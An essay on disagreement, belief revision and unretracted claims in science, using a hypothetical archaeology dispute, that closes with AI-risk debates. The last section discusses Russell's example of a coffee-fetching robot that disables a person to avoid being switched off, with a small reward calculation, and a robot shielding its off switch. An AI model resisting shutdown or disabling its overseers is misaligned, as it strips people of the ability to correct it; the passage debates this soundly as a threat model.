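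Jennifer Lackey takes a middle position: the right response depends on how well justified the belief already was. If a colleague suddenly denies that 2 + 2 = 4, it is more sensible to suspect that something is wrong with the colleague than to doubt the arithmetic. But Christensen points out that strong justification is not always enough. Suppose a friend holds one of a million lottery tickets, and you have added up its numbers and found that it lost. You have excellent reasons for your belief, but if she then checks the ticket herself and shouts that she has won, you shouldn't conclude that she added wrong.

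Real opponents often can't agree that they are peers. If Croft also rejects Lund's dates for three other bridges, each will think the other has been wrong four times. The other three disputes then give each a reason to discount the other's judgment about this bridge, but those disputes are very similar to this one.

This debate gives the curator limited help. If the steadfast theorists are right, Lund may be rational to refuse, but only if she has judged the evidence correctly, and the curator can't tell that from her refusal. Steadfastness also has a drawback for Lund. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* points out, in discussing two palaeontologists, that someone who can easily dismiss a peer's opinion loses a reason to re-examine their own view or look for more evidence.

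### After both sides have shared their arguments

Before Lund and Croft compare notes, each can attribute their disagreement to something the other doesn't know. Croft may not have seen the notebook, and Lund may not know how old the heart of an oak can be. Once they have shared everything, missing information can't explain why they still disagree. Either someone has misjudged the evidence, they started from different assumptions, or the evidence permits more than one reasonable conclusion.

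The philosopher Richard Feldman concludes that peers who still disagree about religion after sharing all their evidence should both suspend judgement. In *Religious disagreements and epistemic rationality*, Holley (2013) replies that people in such disputes never completely share their evidence. Holley also objects that Feldman treats a clash of background assumptions as an ordinary disagreement about how to assess evidence.

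Archaeologists can share more of their evidence than believers and atheists can, but not all of it. Lund can send Croft her notebook but not her memory of cutting the sample. Van Inwagen has argued that someone may hold firm because of an insight they can't communicate. Feldman answers with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window. One seems to see the dean on the lawn, and the other sees nobody. Neither can share their experience, but it would be unreasonable for either to stay as confident as before. Lund's memory can justify her refusal only if she has reason to trust it more than whatever Croft is relying on. She may well have one, since Croft wasn't there when she cut the sample.

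### Aumann's theorem

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that, under certain conditions, people can't knowingly go on disagreeing. If two people have the same prior probabilities, and their posterior probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A posterior is the probability a person assigns to an event after taking their own evidence into account. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that they know it, and so on without end. Two people who tell each other their probabilities, and trust each other, have common knowledge of them.

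Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. Aumann gives an abstract example with four possibilities, which can be told as a card game. A referee draws one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, and Lund and Croft have to say how likely it is to be a 1 or a 4. The referee tells Lund only whether the card is in the lower pair (1 or 2) or the upper pair (3 or 4), and tells Croft only whether it is a 4. Both know these rules. The card is a 1. Lund knows that it is a 1 or a 2, so her probability is one half. Croft knows that it is a 1, 2 or 3, so his is one third.

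Each can work out what probability the other assigns without asking. Lund knows that Croft has heard "not a 4". Croft knows that Lund's probability is one half whichever pair she heard about, because each pair contains one winning card. So they know that they disagree, and neither has a reason to change their probability.

Croft says "one third" aloud. Lund learns nothing from this and repeats "one half". But if the card had been a 3, Croft's answer would have let her rule out the 4, and she would have changed her own answer to zero. Because she didn't, Croft can rule out the 3, and he moves to one half as well. Croft already knew Lund's number, but he learned something from her keeping it after hearing his.

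The general proof starts with the set of possibilities still open given what is common knowledge. If it is common knowledge that Lund's posterior is *q*, then it is *q* for every piece of information she might have within that set, so its average over the set is also *q*. Croft's posterior, if it is common knowledge too, likewise equals its average over the set. Since both average over the same set with the same priors, their posteriors must be equal.

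Outside a card game, people usually don't know how much evidence lies behind each other's probability estimates. Aumann imagines two people tossing a coin that may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely at first. Someone who has seen one head gives the next toss a two-thirds chance of heads, and so does someone who has seen three heads and a tail. If one person says two thirds and the other says one third, each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses. By Aumann's theorem, they will eventually agree if they keep announcing revised probabilities, but archaeologists don't argue this way.

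The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib, write that honest disagreement is impossible "according to well-known theory", though they add that Aumann's result required many strong assumptions. Lund and Croft could honestly fail to meet several of these assumptions. They may have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people's probabilities differ only because their information differs, but Aumann acknowledges that his theorem might count against this, since people who respect each other do disagree. He also suggests that people may disagree because they suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning. The psychologist Amos Tversky had told him that people may also disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. Someone who does this without noticing is biased but not lying. Lund and Croft may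 also not know each other's real views.

### The fog of debate

In *The Fog of Debate*, Ballantyne (2022) compares people in an argument to commanders who can't see the battlefield. To persuade someone efficiently, a speaker needs to know four things, all of which people often get wrong: what the listener thought beforehand, whether the listener understood the argument, whether the listener's other evidence would justify accepting the conclusion, and what the listener's reaction means.

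People who disagree tend to exaggerate how far apart they are. In a survey from the early 1990s, English professors in California who disagreed about the literary canon overestimated their disagreement and underestimated how many books both sides would choose for an introductory course. Speakers also leave out steps that seem obvious to them. A listener with different evidence may not be able to fill in those steps, and will think the argument has a gap.

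Even if Lund has understood Croft perfectly, her reaction may mislead him. She may have begun to doubt her view but hide it to save face, or because she fears that he will use any admission against her. She may give an objection that isn't her real one, so that he can answer it completely without changing her mind. Croft may also misread a clear reaction. If he is sure that his argument is good, he is likely to take "I hadn't thought about that" as a sign of success and an angry denial as a sign that she knows he is right.

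Ballantyne notes that polite people also hide disagreement, nodding at arguments they know to be flawed. Suppose politeness makes opponents concede to 10 per cent of unsound rebuttals instead of 2, while they still concede to 20 per cent of sound ones. A concession then raises the curator's confidence that the rebuttal is sound from 60 to 75 per cent, instead of to 94. A published concession that names the mistake is stronger evidence than a friendly remark after a lecture.

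Croft can learn more by asking Lund whether she would change her mind if he answered her objection. If she says no, the objection isn't her main reason. He could also try arguing her side himself. Ballantyne describes how the philosopher William Lycan, who had long believed that the mind is physical, taught a seminar in 2006 as if he were committed to dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Lycan came to think that the standard objections to dualism, which he had once used in a book, were much weaker than he had supposed. He remained a physicalist, so an opponent who looked only at his official position would have missed the change.

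### How far experts move

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by asking experts for probabilities before and after new evidence arrives. McDiarmid and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, did this for four large projects that repeated earlier psychology experiments. McDiarmid's dissertation, *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), describes the same kind of study with 1,096 participants, who read summaries of the original results and estimated how large each effect was and how likely it was to be more than trivial. They gave new estimates after the replications.

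In a study by McDiarmid and colleagues, psychologists who saw replication results revised their estimates of the original effects in the right direction, and by about as much as they had predicted. Whether the results supported or undermined the original finding, they revised their estimates less than they should have under a Bayesian model that assumed they trusted the replications. The study found no evidence that people revised less when they had a personal stake in an effect, or that they became more critical of a replication when it threatened their existing beliefs. An expert who revises a view only partway may therefore just be slow to learn from evidence of any kind. However, these psychologists were giving estimates to researchers, and an author who has to withdraw a claim under her own name has more to lose.

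The psychologist Philip Tetlock found more resistance among political experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he asked them beforehand how likely various outcomes would be if their own view were right, and how likely if a rival view were. He used the likelihood ratios implied by their answers to calculate how much each expert should revise their confidence in their view once the outcome was known. Experts whose forecasts had failed generally revised it much less than their own earlier answers implied they should.

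Experts whose forecasts had failed defended themselves in several ways. Some said that the conditions for the forecast had never been met, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Others said that the outcome had almost happened. For example, experts who had expected hardliners to keep control of the Soviet Union could point out that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded. Others said that the outcome would still happen later, that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much, or that they had made the right mistake, since overestimating a danger was safer than missing it.

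Any of these defences can sometimes be correct, but Tetlock's experts used them mainly after failures. An expert who blames bad luck for a failed forecast should be equally willing to credit good luck for a successful one. The small movement in the AI risk collaboration is harder to judge, because the outcome was not yet known.

### Telling a reasoned refusal from an evasive one

Suppose Lund answers Croft in one of two ways. In the first, she agrees that the heart of an old oak can be two centuries older than its bark, but denies that her sample came from the heart. She prints the page of her notebook that records the cut, and says she will withdraw the date if anyone finds the centre of the tree in the sample. In the second, she writes that radiocarbon dating is a proven method, that Croft has never excavated a bridge, and that her own claim was only ever that people were crossing the river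 there by 900.

In the first reply, Lund names the step she rejects, so Croft knows what to answer and other people can see whether he has answered it. She also says in advance what would change her mind, as in an adversarial collaboration, and sets a test that others can check and that she could fail. "I'll reconsider if someone shows me a better explanation" would not be enough, because she would decide what counts as better.

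In the second reply, Lund defends a method that Croft never attacked, then replaces her own claim with a weaker one. Narrowing a claim is respectable if the author says she is doing it, and it then counts as a partial concession. Lund instead presents the new claim as what she had meant all along. The curator can catch this by comparing the reply with the wording she copied down at the start. She should also check whether, once Croft has stopped writing, Lund goes back to saying that the bridge stood in 900.

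Distinguishing the two kinds of refusal can change the calculation a lot. Suppose again that Lund concedes to 20 per cent of sound rebuttals and 2 per cent of unsound ones. Suppose also that she gives a specific, checkable reply to 10 per cent of sound rebuttals and 50 per cent of unsound ones, and an evasive reply to the rest.

| Lund's response | If the rebuttal is sound | If it is unsound | Probability that it is sound, starting from 60% |
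|---|---|---|---|
| Concedes | 20% | 2% | 94% |
| Gives a specific, checkable reply | 10% | 50% | 23% |
| Gives an evasive reply | 70% | 48% | 69% |

With these numbers, an evasive refusal makes it more likely that Croft is right, because Lund would probably have used a good answer if she had one. The increase is small, since authors with good answers also write bad replies when they are busy or offended. A practised debater can make a weak reply look specific. The curator should therefore open the notebook before she lowers her estimate to 23 per cent after a specific reply, and ask Lund which step she rejects before raising it to 69 after an evasive one.

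## What it shows when a claim is never publicly revised

Suppose that five years after Croft published his objection, Lund has never mentioned it in print, and her article is still on the journal's website with no correction. One archaeologist takes this to mean that she stands by her date. Another thinks she knows she was wrong and hopes people will forget. Both are guessing, because they know only that she hasn't published anything about the objection.

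### Belief, assertion and the published record

Lund's beliefs, her assertions and the published record can all differ. She might privately stop believing that the bridge stood in 900 but still assert it by repeating it in her next book or telling students that she stands by it. The published record is her article together with any correction, retraction or reply that the journal has attached to it. It changes only when an editor agrees to publish something, and the journal may retract the article even if she still believes all of it.

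In 1992 the psychologist Christopher Chabris and a co-author reported that chess masters recognise positions better when the image reaches the right half of the brain first. Almost three decades later, he disclosed that they had analysed the data in many ways and reported the most favourable result. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) includes his statement among 13 from psychologists who had lost confidence in one of their own findings. Chabris writes that the claims may be true, "but not because of our experiment". This is an undercutting objection to his own argument. An outsider could hardly have raised it, because only the researchers knew how many analyses they had tried.

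Two other contributors, Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine, corrected the record almost as soon as they changed their minds. A colleague who wanted to use their data in a workshop questioned how they had set up their main analysis. They looked into it for a couple of days, found that their key result was no longer statistically significant, and asked the journal to retract the article.

### How often the record changes

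Critics can't always get a rebuttal into the journal that published the original claim. *Post-publication critique at top-ranked journals across scientific disciplines* (Hardwicke, Thibault and colleagues, 2022) examined the rules of 330 journals, 15 from each of 22 disciplines. Only 207 accepted criticism of articles they had published. Where journals set limits, the median was 1,000 words and 12 weeks after publication. *The Lancet* gave letter writers 250 words and two weeks, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* 175 words and three weeks. A timber specialist who read Lund's article a year after publication would have missed the deadline at either journal.

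Cost can be another obstacle. According to Techdirt's *Another Reason Why Diamond Access Makes Sense*, the journal *Ecosphere* asked critics for $2,100 to publish their reply to one of its articles. They refused to pay, and another journal, *Web Ecology*, published the reply. Montesinos (2024), the editor of *Web Ecology*, notes that the original article remained available without comment. Someone who found only that article would have seen no sign that anyone disputed it.

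Published criticism is rare even in journals that accept it. Hardwicke and colleagues checked 2,066 articles from 2018 in such journals and found that 39, or 1.9 per cent, had a link to at least one critique. Fifteen of the 22 disciplines had no linked critiques. This count leaves out criticism on social media, in other journals and in later research articles, so it doesn't show how many of the articles had critics.

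The 39 articles received 58 critiques. The authors replied to 44, and in 41 of those replies they said their main conclusions were unchanged. Only two critiques led to a correction. Hardwicke and colleagues write that authors seemed "almost entirely immune" to criticism, but they didn't judge whether the critics were right. Most of the critiques questioned how the authors had interpreted their results, and 51 of the 58 contained no new data or analysis, so some authors may have had good reason not to change their conclusions. Corrections are so rare that the lack of one should hardly change anyone's confidence in a claim.

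Authors also change their minds without saying so publicly. Rohrer and colleagues surveyed 316 researchers, reached mainly through social media and mailing lists. Forty-four per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and another 14 per cent weren't sure whether they had. Those who had lost confidence described the case for which they felt most responsible. The loss of confidence was public in only 17 per cent of these cases, usually through a later publication, a conference talk or a social media post that had no direct link to the original article.

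The researchers who had kept quiet could each give more than one reason. The most common, at 68 per cent, was that they didn't feel sure enough. Forty-six per cent thought a statement was unnecessary because the finding had attracted little attention, and 33 per cent worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings. A quarter said there was no suitable place to publish a statement, and about as many worried about how people would react.

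People who had doubts about their own work were probably more likely to answer the survey. The 44 per cent also refers to researchers, not articles, so a scientist who no longer trusts one of her 50 articles counts towards it. The survey therefore doesn't show that any particular article has probably lost its author's confidence. Rohrer and colleagues make a deliberately low guess that 1 per cent of empirical articles will eventually lose the confidence of at least one author, which would still be thousands of the articles published each year.

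### Whether readers notice a rebuttal

If most researchers read rebuttals, an unrevised claim would do little harm, because they would know not to rely on it. Several studies have used citations to find out whether they do. Jeannette Banobi and colleagues followed seven well-known fisheries papers published in *Nature* or *Science*. F1000's *Rebut this–nobody will take any notice* (2011) reports that researchers had cited the seven papers 2,982 times and their 24 rebuttals only 323 times. On average, an original paper received 17 times as many citations a year as a rebuttal. The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, adds that citations of the originals didn't fall after the rebuttals appeared, and that only about 5 per cent of them were critical.

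One reader of the blog objected that people in his field stop citing a discredited paper, so a study of citations can't detect them. He is right about any individual reader, but if many had stopped, the original papers should have lost citations, unless new readers began citing them. A stronger reason for caution is that Banobi and colleagues looked at only seven papers, all from one field.

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2024), in *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They collected more than 3,000 letters criticising papers in *Nature*, *Science*, the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and several physics journals, and compared each criticised paper with a similar one from the same journal without such a letter. Over the next three years, the criticised papers gained citations about as fast as the others.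 The letters had no clear effect on their authors' later output either.

The most likely explanation is that few readers saw the letters. In the first few years, only about 10 to 15 per cent of the articles that cited a criticised paper also cited the letter, and the share then declined. Articles on closely related topics cited it more often, which suggests that specialists knew about the criticism and outsiders didn't. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have read a letter without citing it. But curators and journalists from outside the field are probably the kind of readers most likely to miss a rebuttal.

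Even a reader who cites a rebuttal may not have understood it. The Hawthorne effect is the supposed tendency of people to behave differently when they know someone is watching them. It gets its name from studies at an American factory in the 1920s and 1930s, but several scholars have argued that those studies don't support it. Letrud and Hernes (2019), in *Affirmative citation bias in scientific myth debunking*, read 613 articles that cited one of three such critiques. Of these, 468 treated the effect as real, 105 were neutral and 40 rejected it. Of the 468, 404 cited the critique as though it supported the effect.

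Letrud and Hernes usually counted an article as citing a critique in support of the effect even if it mentioned the effect only as something to avoid. As they point out, a researcher persuaded by a critique might never mention the effect, so readers who changed their minds could even be the majority. But a student who searches the literature will mostly find articles that accept the effect, some of which cite the critiques as if they supported it.

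Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found more sign of correction. They studied 228 psychology papers whose results other researchers had tried and failed to reproduce. After the failed replications appeared, the papers received an average of 20.8 citations a year, 14 per cent fewer than the 24.1 predicted from their earlier pattern. The gap widened over time. Some of the remaining citations were critical, so the number of researchers relying on these papers probably fell by more than 14 per cent.

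In economics, however, *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2021) found no such fall. Coupé and Reed started with 204 studies that other economists had tried to replicate, 111 of them unsuccessfully. They matched as many of these as they could with unreplicated studies that had similar citation histories. In the three to five years after the replication, studies that had failed to replicate received about as many citations as studies with a positive or mixed result.

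### Why the studies disagree

The two replication studies used different comparisons. Clark and colleagues compared each paper with its own earlier citation pattern, so their estimate could include anything else that turned psychologists against older work. Many of the failed replications came out while psychologists were publicly debating how reliable their field's research was, and related experiments or changing standards may also have reduced the papers' citations. Coupé and Reed could allow for this better because they compared failed replications with other replications in the same period. But many of the studies they could match closely already had few citations, and their estimates were too imprecise to reliably detect a modest fall. They also followed the studies for only a few years, while the effect in psychology grew with time.

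Citations are also an imperfect measure of belief. Coupé and Reed suggest that a replication may bring attention to the original study, which could offset any citations the study loses. Someone may cite a refuted study as an example of why replications matter. Economists may not have found the replications convincing, but a failed replication should still have reduced their confidence more than a successful one would have.

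Visibility may explain much of the rest. Coupé and Reed cite estimates that retracted papers in biomedicine receive 65 to 69 per cent fewer citations a year than similar papers. Retracted papers usually have much worse faults than papers that attract a critical letter, which may account for part of the difference. But readers who look up a retracted paper will often find a notice attached to it, while a criticised paper may have none. Failed replications in psychology, some of which came from large and well-publicised projects, probably fall between the two in visibility.

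So the number of people still citing Lund's article is little evidence of whether Croft was right. If the curator wants to know whether specialists have rejected his objection, she should look for articles that discuss it. Citations from people who have never heard of the objection don't count for or against it.

### Whether an author owes a reply

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg argues that people in a conversation may normally expect a listener who rejects a statement to show it. Silence then counts as acceptance unless something else explains it. If the same were true in journals, Lund's silence would mean she accepts Croft's objection. But silence in print has many other possible explanations. Lund may not have read the objection, the journal's deadline may have passed, or she may think her original article already answers it.

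Jennifer Lackey, in *The Duty to Object* (2020), argues that the duty to object to false or unsupported statements belongs to a community, as a duty of charity might. Each person's share depends on their status and on whether others have already spoken. By this standard, Lund might not have to reply if a colleague has already made her case. She would have a greater duty to speak if she were a senior professor than if she were a student whose examiner was Croft.

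Unlike other members of the community, however, Lund made the claim, so she has the burden of defending it for as long as she asserts it. She may also be the only person who can answer some questions. Richard Lucas, another contributor to the Loss-of-Confidence Project, explains that he and his co-author left out participants who seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. He still finds that decision compelling, but he admits, as nobody else could have, that they would never have looked for misunderstandings if the results had come out as they wanted.

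No author can answer every critic. If ten people criticise Lund and each reply takes her two weeks, she will spend 20 weeks replying, and some of the critics will write again. It is more reasonable to ask her for one public answer to the strongest objection, which she can cite when others repeat the objection. She owes more if a critic has named a specific error, if other people are relying on her claim, or if the answer depends on records only she holds. She doesn't have to answer a critic who attacks a claim she never made, though a one-sentence correction might save everyone time.

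If Lund has stopped believing her claim, she has a different duty, which is to tell people. This takes much less work than answering ten critics, and if she doesn't do it, others may keep building on a result she no longer trusts. That few people noticed the finding is a reasonable excuse for an article hardly anyone has cited, but it would be a poor one for the most prominent article in the Loss-of-Confidence Project, which had 740 citations.

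Fear for one's reputation is a more understandable reason for silence, but the fear may be exaggerated. In 2015 the psychologists Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked published scientists about hypothetical failed replications. The scientists overestimated how much a failure would damage a researcher's reputation, and thought better of researchers who admitted they were wrong than of those who didn't. Coupé and Reed describe a similar finding from real retractions. After a retraction, the authors' earlier work received 6.9 per cent fewer citations a year, but there was no such loss when they had reported the error themselves. Errors that authors report themselves are probably more innocent, so the admission may not be what protected these authors.

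How to interpret Lund's silence depends more on the harm she expects from admitting she was wrong than on the harm it would actually do. If she expects an admission to ruin her, she may keep quiet long after she has changed her mind. Her silence is then weak evidence that she still believes the claim, even if her colleagues would have forgiven her at once.

### How to read a silence

The curator can still learn something from what Lund has and hasn't written, but she should first find out whether Lund has seen the rebuttal. If Croft's objection appeared in the same journal, the editor may have invited Lund to reply, but if it appeared on a blog, Lund may never have seen it. A citation, a conference programme listing them both or an email from Croft would help show that she had.

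Next, the curator should check whether Lund has repeated the claim since then, looking at writing where she had a reason to mention it. Leaving the date out of a later history of bridges in the region would be informative, but leaving it out of work on Roman pottery would not.

The curator should then compare the wording of Lund's later publications with the original, as she would with a direct reply. One cautious sentence saying that the bridge "may have stood" in 900 proves little, because an editor or co-author could have asked for the change. That explanation is less likely if the same change appears in several publications.

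Finally, the curator should check whether Lund still relies on the same argument. Suppose Lund's new book relies on the diver's pile from 884 and no longer mentions the radiocarbon date. Lund has then kept her claim but dropped her old argument for it without saying so. Croft can fairly say that his objection seems to have worked, but he can't use it against the evidence from the pile.

| Question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
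|---|---|---|
| Did Lund see the rebuttal? | Her silence may be a response to it, but other explanations remain. | Her silence shows nothing about the rebuttal. |
| Has she repeated the claim since? | She still asserts it, so it is fair to ask her to defend it. | If she had good occasions to repeat it, she has probably stopped relying on it. Otherwise this shows nothing. |
| Has she narrowed the wording? | She no longer asserts the full claim in print. The narrower claim needs its own test. | Critics should go on testing the original wording. |
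| Has she replaced the argument? | She has probably stopped relying on the old one. The new one needs its own test. | If she still asserts the claim, it rests on the argument that Croft attacked. |

These answers show what Lund is prepared to defend, and so which claim and argument the curator should examine, but they don't show whether the bridge stood in 900.

A dispute about fisheries shows how much such a search can reveal. In 2006 Boris Worm and colleagues published a paper in *Science* on how species loss affects what people get from the sea. They projected that all the fish and other seafood then caught would have collapsed by 2048 if current trends continued, and the press release featured this projection prominently. Ten rebuttals followed, three of them by the fisheries scientist Ray Hilborn. Branch (2013), in *Citation Patterns of a Controversial and High-Impact Paper*, later examined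 664 papers that cited the original. Branch had written one of the rebuttals, so he was not a neutral observer.

Worm had certainly seen the criticism. He and Hilborn met for a radio interview and decided to work together. The original authors also almost stopped repeating the projection. Of the 55 citing papers with at least one original author, only one mentioned 2048. Other researchers mentioned it in 72 of their 609 papers, and at that rate the original authors would have mentioned it six or seven times. Their interests may explain part of the difference, because they were also more likely than others to cite the paper for its main subject, the effects of losing species.

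In 2009 Worm, Hilborn, Branch and others published a joint analysis with a less gloomy outlook. They found that 63 per cent of the fisheries they assessed had too few fish to give the largest sustainable catch. But in seven of ten well-studied ecosystems, people were no longer fishing faster than the stocks could sustain. Banobi and colleagues describe this paper as reversing the earlier projection.

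It is fair to say that the original authors had largely stopped asserting the projection, and that Worm had put his name to a different outlook. This doesn't show that each of them thought the projection had been a mistake. It assumed that current trends would continue, so someone could drop it because fishing had changed and still think the calculation was sound in 2006. In 2010, a newspaper still announced in a headline that people would eat fish stocks to extinction by 2050.

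The curator should be just as careful when she describes Lund. To write "Lund has not withdrawn her claim", she only has to check the journal and Lund's later work. To write "Lund maintains her claim", she needs a recent statement in which Lund does so. To write "Lund could not answer Croft", she needs evidence that Lund saw the objection and tried to answer it, and silence alone doesn't show that. If the curator wants to write about what Lund believes, she should send Lund the objection and ask.

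## Claims about AI risk that stood unrevised after a debate

Authors challenged in public often answer their critics without revising their claims. This happened in two of the three disputes about AI risk described here, one over a claim by people worried about advanced AI and the other over a claim by sceptics. In the third, two researchers turned part of their disagreement into forecasts, and one conceded when the result came in. In each dispute, one can ask whether anyone conceded, whether an ideal agnostic would be moved, whether the research community reached closure, and whether the evidence is sufficient.

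### Whether GPT-4 made human values easier to specify

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines a device that grants wishes stated in physical terms. A man whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be further from its centre. The device could grant this by throwing her out of the building or getting her out with terrible burns. To rule out every bad result, the man would have to spell out almost everything he cares about.

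Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute often mentioned the complexity of human values when they explained why alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, is hard. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of AI for a work of fiction.

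In 2023 Matthew Barnett argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger should become more optimistic because GPT-4 usually gives sensible answers to ethical questions and does what users mean, even when their literal words would allow something else. Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and he did not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He argued that people now nearly had a function they could consult to rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person does, and that MIRI's researchers had expected specifying such a function to be hard too.

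Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the argument. He had never thought that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. The hard part was getting the right content into its preferences, and the complexity of human values mattered because an AI would be unlikely to acquire such complicated preferences by chance. Bensinger added that GPT-4 was good news only if someone could say how to use its command of language to solve part of the alignment problem. Another reply compared Barnett's function to a program that phones a random person and asks what is good, which would also be short, but which nobody thinks would make a superintelligence safe. Barnett's supporters answered that a stranger on the phone could not follow the AI's plans, whereas a language model could be part of the AI itself.

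In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He explained that the essay was about how complex human values are, which matters for what an AI has to *want*. Barnett answered that he couldn't tell whether the note was aimed at him, but that he had never attributed that view to MIRI and had said so repeatedly. He argued that, with a reliable function for rating outcomes, developers would only have to make an AI care about that function, a simpler target than human values in all their detail.

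Yudkowsky objected that nobody can simply connect a function to an AI. The function has to exist physically, perhaps as a person pressing a button, and the AI might then drug the person or seize the button. Barnett replied that this was a different problem, and said his own point was about "outer alignment", which means giving an AI the right objective. Yudkowsky rejected the term because other people had invented it years after he wrote the essay. Barnett said he was only using it as a description.

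Their disagreement is partly about what MIRI had claimed, and at least three statements are in play.

| Possible claim | Who says MIRI made it | What GPT-4 shows |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence could not predict human judgements. | Neither side | Nothing that either side disputes |
| People will struggle to obtain a usable function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person. | Barnett | Good evidence against it in everyday cases, much less in unfamiliar ones |
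| Nobody knows how to make a powerful AI reliably pursue human values. | Both sides | Little, unless someone can use the function to shape what an AI pursues |

MIRI's own texts don't settle which reading is right. Its technical agenda warns that a system smart enough to work out the intended goals must also be built to pursue them, which is Yudkowsky's distinction. The same passage calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out the operators' full intentions in machine-readable form, which sounds like Barnett's version. But it then suggests that an AI could learn values from training data, much as it learns to recognise cats, so MIRI did not think people would have to write everything out. Barnett's best evidence may be a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". But "safely" could refer to what happens when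 a powerful system acts on those preferences.

One reader also pointed out that the complexity of human values could support two different arguments. It might make those values hard for developers to specify, in which case a ready-made function would help a lot. Or developers might have so little control over an AI's goals that it is unlikely to end up with any particular complex one, and a function describing the right goal would not give them that control. Barnett's objection works against the first argument but mostly does not address the second. Another reader noted that the second argument makes even fairly simple values unlikely, so the complexity of human values adds little to it.

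The first step in testing a rebuttal is to agree on what the claim was. Barnett and Yudkowsky never did this, so neither could show that the other was wrong about the same statement.

Nobody conceded the main point. Bensinger admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good at language so early, and Soares agreed that one possible worry, that an AI would grow up with little exposure to humanity, doesn't apply to language models. An ideal agnostic who read the old texts would probably accept that MIRI had sometimes presented specification as a difficulty in its own right, but would have less reason to think that alignment had become much easier. A defender of MIRI's view argued that a powerful system that searches hard enough for plans people would approve of in writing may find some that win approval without being good, and that GPT-4's sensible answers do not rule this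 out. In 2024 Barnett was still complaining that Yudkowsky kept missing his point. The evidence supports only a modest version of Barnett's claim, that language models can judge ordinary outcomes about as well as people can.

### Whether AI will try to avoid being switched off

In September 2019 Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people greatly overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover. They wrote that intelligence is a means of achieving goals and does not supply the goals. In their view, animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, and AI systems, which did not evolve, will lack one unless someone builds it in. They also noted that orangutans are intelligent but mostly solitary, and that female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies. They concluded that the drive to dominate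 has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

When LeCun shared the article online, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. A person may switch it off before it succeeds, and the robot has a button that disables that person. The robot will press the button, though nobody gave it a survival instinct, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that very different goals can make the same means, such as staying switched on, worth pursuing.

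Whether the robot in Russell's example should press the button depends on how much reward it loses by doing so. Suppose fetching the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, the person will switch it off with probability *p*, and pressing the button reduces its reward by *c*. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1 − *c*. Pressing is therefore better whenever *c* is less than *p*. In Russell's example only coffee matters, so *c* is zero and even a tiny chance of being switched off makes pressing the better choice.

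Most of the replies amounted to reasons why *c* would be large. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. LeCun said designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. If the designers set the penalty for harming anyone at, say, 10, the robot will never press the button. LeCun added that people could change the objective when problems appeared, that machines are physically vulnerable, and that a second machine built only to stop the first would win.

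Zador also suggested that an all-powerful robot would not need to kill anyone because it could put a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Zador's suggestion supports Russell's point, because a robot that shields its switch is preserving itself.

Russell then argued that people already give machines the wrong objectives, as when social media companies programmed their systems to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing this years earlier, which he saw as an ordinary case of developers noticing side effects and fixing the problem. Russell took it as proof that a large company could make exactly the mistake LeCun had called stupid.

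Yoshua Bengio, trying to identify the central disagreement, thought that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem of wrong objectives, while Russell did not want to take even that much risk with humanity's survival. Bengio also worried that more powerful systems would leave people less time to notice a mistake. LeCun agreed that nobody can foresee all the effects of an objective, so people must be able to update it. He doubted that anyone would accidentally build a system that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. "Existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such," he wrote. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, since nobody had designed the fossil fuel industry to endanger humanity.

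Russell's example rebuts the statement that AI will seek to preserve itself only if someone builds in that drive, because a single counterexample refutes a statement that general. It only undercuts the broader claim that an accidental takeover is very unlikely. It removes one of LeCun and Zador's reasons for that claim, but good safeguards might still make a takeover unlikely. LeCun mostly defended the argument about safeguards, without saying that the statement about self-preservation needed correcting.

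One researcher who was then trying to prove when seeking power is the best strategy later called the whole exchange confused. In his view, the participants should have asked how likely power-seeking is to be the best strategy, given the goals a system might have. He thought the orangutans did show that an intelligent creature need not seek power. But future AI systems may not resemble orangutans, and an orangutan with much greater abilities might behave differently.

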